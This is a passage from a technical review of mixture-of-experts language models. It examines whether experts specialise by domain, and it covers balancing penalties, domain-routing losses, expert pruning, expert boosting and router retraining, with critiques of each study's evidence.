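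Purity also depended on depth. In an eight-layer version with experts in four layers, the first expert layer had low purity at every setting, while the last had higher purity than any of the one-layer models.

### Larger models and ordinary text

To check their findings at a larger scale, Falke and colleagues trained models with 9.6 billion parameters, 35 times as many as the small models, on two trillion tokens of Dolma 3, an ordinary training mix. The penalty covered 4, 16 or 64 sequences, and utilisation was about 0.96 in each case. Covering more sequences reduced prediction error on all validation sets, and reduced it more on specialised text such as arXiv papers and mathematics than on general web pages.

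Wider balancing also improves prediction in the larger models, but this doesn't show that domain experts cause the improvement. Dolma 3 has no agreed division into domains, so the researchers could not measure purity on it. When they trained the 98 small models on Dolma 3, the combined score from the testbed had a rank correlation of only −0.28 with prediction error. They attribute the weak correlation to noise and the uneven mix of domains. It could also mean that a sharp division among experts matters less for ordinary text.

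Qiu and colleagues had already tested wider balancing in models with 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters. Their processors exchanged counts of how often each expert ran, and each processor computed the penalty from the combined counts. This added little communication, because each processor sent only one number per expert. When the processors together could not hold a whole batch, the researchers added up the counts over several steps.

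| Model | Sequences covered | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion parameters | 4 | 7.35 | 49.0 | 21.3 |
| | 512 | 7.20 | 49.8 | 25.4 |
| 15 billion parameters | 16 | 5.78 | 60.0 | 48.1 |
| | 512 | 5.60 | 60.8 | 54.3 |
| 43 billion parameters | 8 | 5.86 | 55.0 | 42.1 |
| | 128 | 5.78 | 57.3 | 46.3 |

Expert use also differed between the two penalties. With the narrow penalty, no expert was selected more than 15% of the time on code or mathematics, and nearly all experts were used equally on English literature. With the wide penalty, many experts were selected more than 20% of the time on mathematics. General Chinese text, Chinese law and Chinese literature shared many of their most-used experts, few of which were among the most-used for code. These are usage counts, so they don't show whether the model needed those experts.

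Computing the penalty over the full batch also averages over more tokens, which alone might have helped. To test this, the researchers computed the penalty from only as many tokens as a micro-batch holds, drawn at random from the full batch. In the 3.4-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full batch (8.038) and clearly better than with ordinary micro-batches (8.167). The variety of the text therefore matters much more than the number of tokens.

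Weakening the narrow penalty barely helped. Widening it from 2 sequences to 512 after a tenth of the training steps gave just over half the improvement of wide balancing from the start, which fits the finding that routing settles early. Wide balancing also made each training step of the largest model 5.8% slower, mainly because the load on individual processors became less even. Adding a very weak micro-batch penalty reduced the slowdown to 2.6%, with little loss of quality.

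### Training that asks for domain experts

Wide balancing only permits domain experts. Other researchers have added a term to the training objective that rewards them directly.

Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, assign each task to an expert and penalise the router when it gives that expert a low probability:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × sum over tokens of log *p*(the expert assigned to the token's task)

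This is the usual objective for training a classifier, with the assigned expert as the correct class.

One experiment tested a task-routing loss on a tiny one-layer model with synthetic sentences. Each task was one kind of fact, such as which country a landmark is in, and the sentences came from five templates filled with pairs of names. When the model was trained on next-token prediction alone, or with a balancing penalty added, tasks did not clearly match experts. With the task-routing loss, each of 20 tasks went mostly to one of seven experts.

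The task-routing loss gave the highest accuracy in 14 of the 16 combinations of task and number of experts that used more than one expert. Compared with next-token prediction alone, it raised accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points and lowered it by at most 0.4. However, each of these sentences belongs to exactly one task, and the task is rarely so clear in ordinary text.

Nandakumar and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer can have a separate expert for each task. In their construction, one attention head extracts the template, another extracts the subject of the sentence, and the router uses only the template. Each expert needs at most *L* × *T* + *N* neurons, where *L* is the maximum template length, *T* is the number of templates for its task, and *N* is a limit on the number of facts.

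The proof sets the weights by hand, so it does not show that training would find them. It also seems to need the first words of a sentence to identify the task. In the paper's example, "Paris is in France" and "English is spoken widely in Canada" belong to different tasks, but their templates are the same up to and including the word "is", so a router that uses only the template cannot separate them at that point.

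Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, applied a similar idea to real text. They average the full gating output over each domain in a batch, compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between every pair of domains, and penalise small divergences. For one pair, the loss is

−log(divergence + 0.00000001).

The loss is 18.4 for two domains with identical average gating outputs and 0.37 for two that share no experts, whose divergence is ln 2 = 0.69. The loss requires a domain label for each text but does not specify which experts serve which domain.

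They trained models on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematical text, labelled with either three domains (one for each collection) or 49. The 49 domains were 24 English topics, 24 Chinese topics and mathematics. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary training | 3 labels | 49 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 34.13 | 33.98 | 34.91 |
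| 8 billion parameters | 35.10 | 35.54 | 35.77 |
| 15 billion parameters | 35.59 | 36.34 | 36.65 |

The gains are small, and the smallest model did slightly worse with three labels. Guessing gives about 25% on multiple-choice tests with four options, so these models have learned only part of what the benchmarks measure. Li, Chen and colleagues found the same ranking at four late checkpoints of the largest model, but checkpoints from one run cannot show how much separate runs would differ. The extra computation slowed training by about 2%.

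The new loss changed the experts. In the largest model, different domains activated more distinct sets of experts, and many experts received mostly one kind of text. Shuffling the rows of the router's weight matrix in one layer at a time, which sends tokens to the wrong experts, raised perplexity in every model, and in most layers the increase was larger after training with the new loss. The experts had therefore become harder to swap, but experts that specialise in a narrow task such as closing brackets, rather than in a domain, would also be hard to swap.

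Training error was slightly higher when the researchers treated every document as its own domain than when they used 49 domain labels. They suggest that the finer labels separate documents that would benefit from sharing experts.

### One choice of experts for a whole text

Another way to encourage experts to specialise by domain is to route each sequence as a whole, so that its commas and digits go to the same experts as its technical terms. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (Fan, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) compares this with token-level routing in small models that select two of four experts. One set of models was trained on Wikipedia in English, German, French and Italian, and the other on English web text. The table gives the models' perplexity.

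| Routing | Wikipedia in four languages | English web text |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 9.91 | 22.63 |
| Each sequence, with a new choice in every layer | 10.67 | 24.98 |
| Each sequence, with one choice for all layers | 11.61 | 25.69 |
| Dense model using as many parameters per token | 10.83 | 24.39 |

Routing whole sequences lowered quality so much that most of the advantage over a dense model disappeared, and on English web text the dense model was better. Assigning experts by language did no better, with a perplexity of 11.72. This agrees with the testbed, where prediction was worst when every token had to stay with its language's experts.

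Fan and colleagues found weak signs that sequence-level routing followed topics when they tested the models on six MMLU subjects, but it did not separate the four languages at all. This need not conflict with the testbed result, because the four languages share an alphabet, unlike nearly all of those in the testbed, and the models had only four experts per layer.

A router with fixed random weights did about as well as a learned one, with a perplexity of 9.81 for token-level routing on the Wikipedia text. Drawing new random weights at every step raised the perplexity to 11.75. The rest of the model can adapt to an arbitrary division of the text as long as the division stays the same, which suggests that good prediction does not require a division that matches human domains.

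### One expert for each data source

*DEMix Layers* (2021) gave each domain its own expert and used labels of each text's source to choose among them. Users can mix experts for unfamiliar text, add an expert for a new domain or remove one they don't want. The method needs those labels, and the researchers tested it on only a few large domains, though real domains contain many smaller ones.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea for organisations that want to contribute to a model without sharing their data. They start from a dense model trained on public text. Each data owner copies that model's feed-forward networks, trains the copies on private data as a new expert, and keeps the rest of the model fixed. The owner also trains one row of the router, which starts as the average embedding of a sample of the owner's documents. The developers then stack these rows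 into one router to combine the experts.

The full model has a public expert and seven others for sources such as news, code and Reddit. Text tended to activate the expert for its own source, but the public expert was also often active, and different layers used different combinations of experts. The routing does recover the sources here, but the sources were built into the router's starting weights. With random starting values instead, the router's rows became very similar to one another and the merged model performed worse.

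Shi and colleagues tested separate training on a smaller version with four experts, which averaged 47.8 on 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A mixture of experts trained jointly on all the data scored 51.5, which is 3.7 points higher than separate training, but needed twice the computation. With equal computation, and therefore half the data, joint training scored 46.3, which is 1.5 points lower than separate training.

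### Domain experts without domain labels

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, obtained domain experts using only the boundaries between documents. In each layer, their method averages the full gating output over a document and restricts the document's tokens to a pool of the experts with the highest averages. The pool size varies at random from 8 experts to all 127 routed experts, so that the model learns to work with pools of any size. Unlike in sequence-level routing, each token can choose different experts within the pool.

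The researchers trained EMO and an ordinary mixture of experts on a trillion tokens each, then compared average routing for 24 domains of web text. In the ordinary model, most pairs of domains had a cosine similarity above 0.6. The domains were much easier to tell apart in EMO, with similarities below 0.4, especially in later layers. When the researchers grouped tokens by their routing, the ordinary model's groups corresponded to prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's corresponded to subjects such as health, American politics and film reviews.

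EMO needed wide balancing because a micro-batch penalty made training unstable, but wide balancing alone is apparently not enough to produce domain experts in ordinary text. Wang, Bhagia and Min list micro-batch balancing among the outdated features of OLMoE, the older model on which they based their design, so the ordinary model in their comparison presumably used wide balancing too. That model's routing still followed kinds of word more than subjects. Wide balancing therefore allows domain experts, but ordinary training does not reliably produce them.

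OLMoE's training batches were large, but its balancing penalty covered only part of each one, which may explain some of the mixing that Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde found in its experts. Strong arXiv specialists still developed, perhaps because a micro-batch can contain documents from several sources.

EMO's quality was close to that of the ordinary model but slightly lower on most tests:

| Test | Ordinary mixture of experts | EMO |
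|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with free answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

A subset of EMO's experts can work without the rest. For each subject area in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts with the highest average gating output on a few sample questions. EMO's scores fell by about one percentage point, and the ordinary model's by about ten.

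## What happens when experts are removed or favoured

An expert can receive many of a domain's tokens even if the model doesn't need it for that domain. To find out which experts a model depends on, researchers delete experts, raise their routing scores or run different ones, and then measure the effect on the output.

In these experiments, deleting the least-used half of a model's experts can destroy its ability to write code, yet for most tokens a different set of experts would have done almost as well. Raising the router scores of experts associated with a subject often improves answers in that subject, but few of the studies checked whether raising the scores of other experts would have had the same effect.

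### Use and need

An expert's use in a domain is the share of the domain's tokens that it processes. The model's need for the expert is how much worse it predicts that domain's text without it. Three invented experts show how the two can come apart:

| Expert | Share of physics tokens | Share of novel tokens | Rise in error on physics without it | Rise in error on novels without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
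| A | 40% | 5% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 12% | 12% | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Expert A would look like the physics expert based on usage counts, but the model can replace it. Physics depends on expert B, whose usage looks ordinary. Expert C is not a domain expert either, because the model depends on it for everything.

An expert can be replaceable because the router selects another when it is deleted. For example, if the gating output is (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) and the router selects two experts, their rescaled weights are 0.625 and 0.375. If expert 2 is deleted, the router selects expert 3 instead, and the weights become 0.77 and 0.23. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich et al., 2025) shows that the error comes mainly from the difference between the deleted expert's output and its substitute's. If the two outputs are similar, the deletion does little harm, even if the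 deleted expert ran often.

How much a model needs an expert therefore depends on which other experts remain. If two experts have learned nearly the same thing about chemical formulas, deleting either one may not affect performance, while deleting both could reduce it substantially. A test that removes one expert at a time would miss this. The trigger-word test by Herbst and colleagues showed which next tokens an expert's output favours, but not whether the layer could work without that output.

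### Deleting half of the experts

To save memory, Lasby and colleagues shrank large models by deleting the lowest-scoring experts in every layer, without any further training. They scored each expert by multiplying its mixing weight by the length of its output and averaging the result over only the tokens on which the expert ran. Because this score ignores how often an expert runs, the method can remove a frequently used expert that contributes little each time before a rarely used one that contributes a lot.

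They compared this with deleting the least-used experts. The table gives average scores on two coding benchmarks with half the experts removed.

| Model | All experts | Least-used half deleted | Lowest-scoring half deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.558 | 0.452 | 0.541 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.580 | 0.308 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.636 | 0.010 | 0.619 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.631 | 0.056 | 0.624 |

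The two largest models could hardly write a working program without their least-used experts, but lost very little when the same number of experts was removed by the other rule. Low use is therefore a poor guide to which experts a model can do without. It is a better guide for small cuts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, deleting the least-used quarter left the coding score at 0.553.

An expert that is rarely used can easily be essential for code. If an expert ran on one token in a hundred, independently for each token, it would run at least once in 95% of 300-token programs, and one wrong token can break a program.

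Lasby and colleagues also found that coding accuracy fell sharply, to zero for several of the reduced models, when they scored experts on general web pages instead of code. The experts that matter most for web pages are therefore not enough for writing code, which is evidence of a division of labour between large groups of experts.

However, the experts may not be divided by subject. The code examples were instructions with answers in the chat format, while the web pages were plain text. Some of the removed experts may have handled the chat format, since the chat template strongly affects routing in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b.

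The reverse test gives weaker evidence of a division. When experts were deleted based on their scores on code, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 97% of its coding score, but its average on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.721 to 0.503. Scoring the experts on web pages instead improved the multiple-choice results only slightly, so most of that loss came from having fewer experts, not from keeping the wrong ones.

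The experts a model needs can also differ between prompts and responses. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in gpt-oss-20b's last layers, as described earlier, the model's predictions got worse on text that included responses but hardly changed on prompts. This happened with both the model's own responses and responses from elsewhere, so the model's own style did not explain it. Testing only on prompts would have made the other 20 experts look dispensable.

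Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also say that DeepSeek treats sensitivity to deletion as a sign of specialisation, because removing the most used experts should hurt performance more if experts duplicate one another less. This is a sound test of redundancy, but it does not show whether the experts divide the work by subject, by kind of word or in some other way.

### Boosting one expert for mathematics

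The most direct claim that domain experts exist comes from Do and colleagues, who raised the scores of selected experts. They first look for the tokens that matter in a domain. A token is "domain-specific" if removing it would change the model's prediction error noticeably. Testing every token this way would be slow, so they estimate its importance from the gradient of the error with respect to the token's embedding, and count the top 15% to 50% of tokens as domain-specific. The rest are "common". An expert's score for domain *D* is then

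score = P(expert runs | *D*) × [P(token is specific | expert runs) − P(token is common | expert runs)].

The experts with the highest scores are the domain-specific ones.

Because this score does not compare domains, an expert that runs on nearly all the important tokens in mathematics, law and biology would count as specific to all three.

The score also behaves oddly when most of an expert's tokens are common, because the bracket is then negative. For example, an expert that runs on half the tokens of a domain, 45% of them important, scores 0.5 × (0.45 − 0.55) = −0.05. An expert that runs on 1% of the tokens, 30% of them important, scores −0.004 and so ranks higher.

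Do and colleagues tested the idea on ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters. They used a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options. In each model, they tripled the routing weight of the highest-scoring expert. All ten models improved, by 3% to 45%.

The sample probably contained little more than a hundred questions, so the standard error of each accuracy is 4 or 5 percentage points, and the smallest gains could be noise. Ten improvements out of ten are harder to attribute to chance. But Do and colleagues report no control run in which they boosted a random expert, or one with a high score in another subject. The gains show that changing one expert's weight can help, but not that it helps because of the expert's link to mathematics.

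Results outside the target domain would have helped to show whether the experts are specific to a subject. If boosting the mathematics expert also improved answers about law, the expert would be generally useful and not specific to mathematics. Do and colleagues include a section on "non-target domains", but it tests the same subjects as before, using biology, physics and chemistry questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The gains there show that the boost works on new questions, but not whether it is specific to a subject. The largest gain, 36.8 percentage points, is also less impressive than it looks, because it amounts to seven more correct answers on only 19 biology questions.

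Other results in the study suggest a more general cause. On MMLU-Pro chemistry, gpt-oss-120b's score rose from 50.2% to 79.2% with boosted experts, to 78.0% with an earlier method that boosts experts associated with general reasoning, and to 79.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. Since three such different methods gave nearly the same large gain, the original model was most likely doing unusually badly for a reason unrelated to chemistry experts, such as answering in the wrong format.

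The size of the boost had a puzzling effect too. For biology questions with gpt-oss-20b, Do and colleagues varied the number of boosted experts and the multiplier:

| Experts boosted (best multiplier) | Accuracy | Multiplier (20 experts) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 0.1 | 77.0% |
| 5 | 73.6% | 0.5 | 76.3% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 5 | 78.7% |
| 20 | 78.7% | 10 | 77.0% |
| 50 | 74.1% | 50 | 68.0% |

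Boosting the five or ten most domain-specific experts made the model worse, and cutting the weights of 20 experts to a tenth worked as well as multiplying them by ten. If these experts were the model's biology specialists, weakening them should have hurt performance. The study reports the best setting's score, 78.7%, as its main result for biology, so the reported gain includes some luck in the choice of setting.

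The method may explain part of the puzzle, because it multiplies the expert's router logit by a constant. Tripling a logit of 2 raises it to 6, but tripling a logit of −1 lowers it to −3. A multiplier above one therefore favours the expert on tokens where its logit is positive and works against it where the logit is negative, and a multiplier below one can do the reverse.

### Domain experts and driver experts

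Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, distinguish the experts a model uses for a domain from those that influence its output. They studied Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on recognising emotions in television dialogue, answering MMLU questions and solving GSM8K mathematics problems.

Their domain experts are those with a high value of (1 − *H*) × *A*, where *A* is how often the expert runs on the domain and *H* is the average of −*p* log *p* for its mixing weight *p*. With natural logarithms, −*p* log *p* is never above 0.37, so the score is always between 63% and 100% of *A*. The score therefore mostly reflects how often an expert runs, and an expert that runs often in every domain scores high in all of them.

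Hu and colleagues, by contrast, identify driver experts by intervention. They disturb an expert's routing score, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the distribution over next tokens changes. The experts that change it most are the drivers. This measures influence, which is closer than usage to whether the model needs an expert, but an expert that influences every kind of text would also qualify.

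They then multiplied the logits of each group by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. Raising the logits improved results by an average of 2.08% for domain experts and 3.00% for driver experts, and lowering them reduced accuracy. For example, Mixtral's accuracy on emotions fell from 51.4% to 44.1% when they lowered the domain experts' logits, and to 43.1% when they lowered the driver experts' logits.

Weakening the driver experts lowered accuracy more than weakening the domain experts in most cases, which suggests that an expert's influence is a better predictor than its usage of how much the model needs it. Like the study by Do and colleagues, however, this one did not test random experts for comparison, and disturbing a trained router in any way might lower accuracy. The mathematics results also probably contain an error, because strengthening the domain experts and strengthening the driver experts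 gave accuracies identical to four decimal places in all three models, although weakening the two groups gave different ones.

### Steering other languages towards the same experts

Bandarkar and colleagues ran a more careful experiment, based on their finding that models handle a language better when its middle-layer routing resembles that of English. They identified mathematics and medicine experts from usage counts on English text, then favoured those experts when the model answered questions in other languages. One version added half a standard deviation of the layer's logits to each chosen expert's logit. The other set the logit just above the highest in the layer, which forces the expert to run on every token.

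The table gives accuracy before and after the intervention, averaged over 10 languages for mathematics and 13 for medicine. The English figures come from the same tests.

| Model | Mathematics experts favoured | Mathematics, other languages | Mathematics, English | Medicine, other languages | Medicine, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 | 76.4 → 78.0 | 95.2 → 94.8 | 68.2 → 69.1 | 82.4 → 83.1 |
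| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | 57.5 → 58.9 | 88.0 → 85.6 | 57.8 → 58.8 | 75.5 → 75.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 | 68.9 → 71.5 | 89.6 → 89.2 | 63.8 → 64.5 | 79.0 → 78.1 |

The average gains are small but appear in all six comparisons. In English, the same boost slightly lowered mathematics scores in every model. The router presumably selects these experts about as often as is useful in English but too rarely in other languages, so the boost would be correcting a routing error rather than adding mathematical ability. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* also reports consistent gains from steering middle layers towards experts that dominant languages share, especially for related languages.

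Bandarkar and colleagues also report that random or slightly misplaced changes to the router generally made the models worse, as did favouring experts just outside the middle layers. This makes it unlikely that boosting just any experts would have helped. They tuned the selection threshold and the strength of the boost for each model, which can inflate small gains. In their main results, they boosted each subject's experts only on questions in that subject, so these results can't show whether the mathematics experts would have helped with medicine.

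Switching experts off never improved results, but it showed where the models needed them. Bandarkar and colleagues could suppress many language-specialised experts in the middle layers, and subject-specialised experts in the early and late layers, with little harm. Suppressing language-specialised experts in the early and late layers, and subject-specialised experts in the middle layers, caused a large drop. The models therefore needed the experts they strongly preferred for a language or subject in some layers but not in others.

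Favouring can also mean training only some experts. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that process both images and text. It multiplied each expert's router row by the matrix that produces next-token scores, and labelled the expert "medical", for example, if at least nine of the ten highest-scoring tokens were medical. Further training of only the experts whose label fitted the task changed 21.7% to 47.0% of the parameters, and matched or beat training the whole model on mathematics, medical and satellite-image tasks.

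Many experts receive these labels, though. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, 44 of the 128 experts counted as mathematical, 34 as satellite-image experts and 23 as medical. A random group of the same size might also have had enough capacity to learn the new task, so the labels matter only if such a group does worse. Marsili and colleagues also found that domains were much more distinct in how the models handled images than in how they handled text, where part of speech explained more than domain did.

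### Other experts for the same token

A router may also send tokens to experts that are not the best available. Yoon and colleagues tested this by comparing the router's set of experts with 32 alternative sets of the same size, which they created by adding random noise to the router's highest scores (see the section on gating outputs).

For most tokens, it hardly mattered which experts the router chose. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, alternative sets of experts gave the right token an average probability above 90% in 79% of cases. In those cases, the router's set gave it 99.6% on average and the best alternative 99.8%, so the particular experts the model used were not necessary.

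The choice mattered on the hard tokens, where the alternatives averaged 50% or less. Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in the last layers of four models:

| Model | Hard tokens | Router's set was the best of 33 | Router's set was in the top ten | Probability of the right token, router's set → best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.9% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 40.2% → 60.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.8% | 1.8% | 44.8% | 26.2% → 38.1% |
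| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 11.9% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 42.6% → 67.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 14.8% | 6.4% | 59.0% | 57.3% → 78.1% |

A randomly picked set would be best 3% of the time and in the top ten 30% of the time. In three of the models, the router's set reached the top ten more often than chance, and in OLMoE it was also the best more often than chance, so Yoon and colleagues go too far in calling the router uninformative on hard tokens. One would expect the router's set to be often fairly good but rarely the best in this test, because the alternatives are random variations on the router's own ranking. The router's set sits in the middle of them, and the extreme results, good or bad, tend to come from unusual combinations.

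The pattern also held in an early and a middle layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the best alternative gained 11 to 13 percentage points on hard tokens, compared with 20 in the last layer. Later layers can partly compensate for a poor choice in an earlier one, but a poor choice in the last layer can't be corrected this way.

These gains are overstated, as noted earlier, so Yoon and colleagues also checked whether a router could learn to make better choices. They retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than a thousandth of a percent of the model's parameters, on about 2,000 correct solutions. When an alternative set of experts predicted a difficult token better than the router's current set, the training raised the scores of experts found only in the alternative set and lowered the scores of those found only in the current set.

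They then gave 90 competition problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, with 160 attempts at each. Both models became slightly more likely to solve a problem within a given number of attempts. The experts had not changed, so some of the models' mistakes came from the selection of experts. The retrained router still left much of the possible gain unused. On hard tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B's solutions, the best alternative set of experts was ahead of the router's choice by 20.5 percentage points, compared with 19.2 before retraining.
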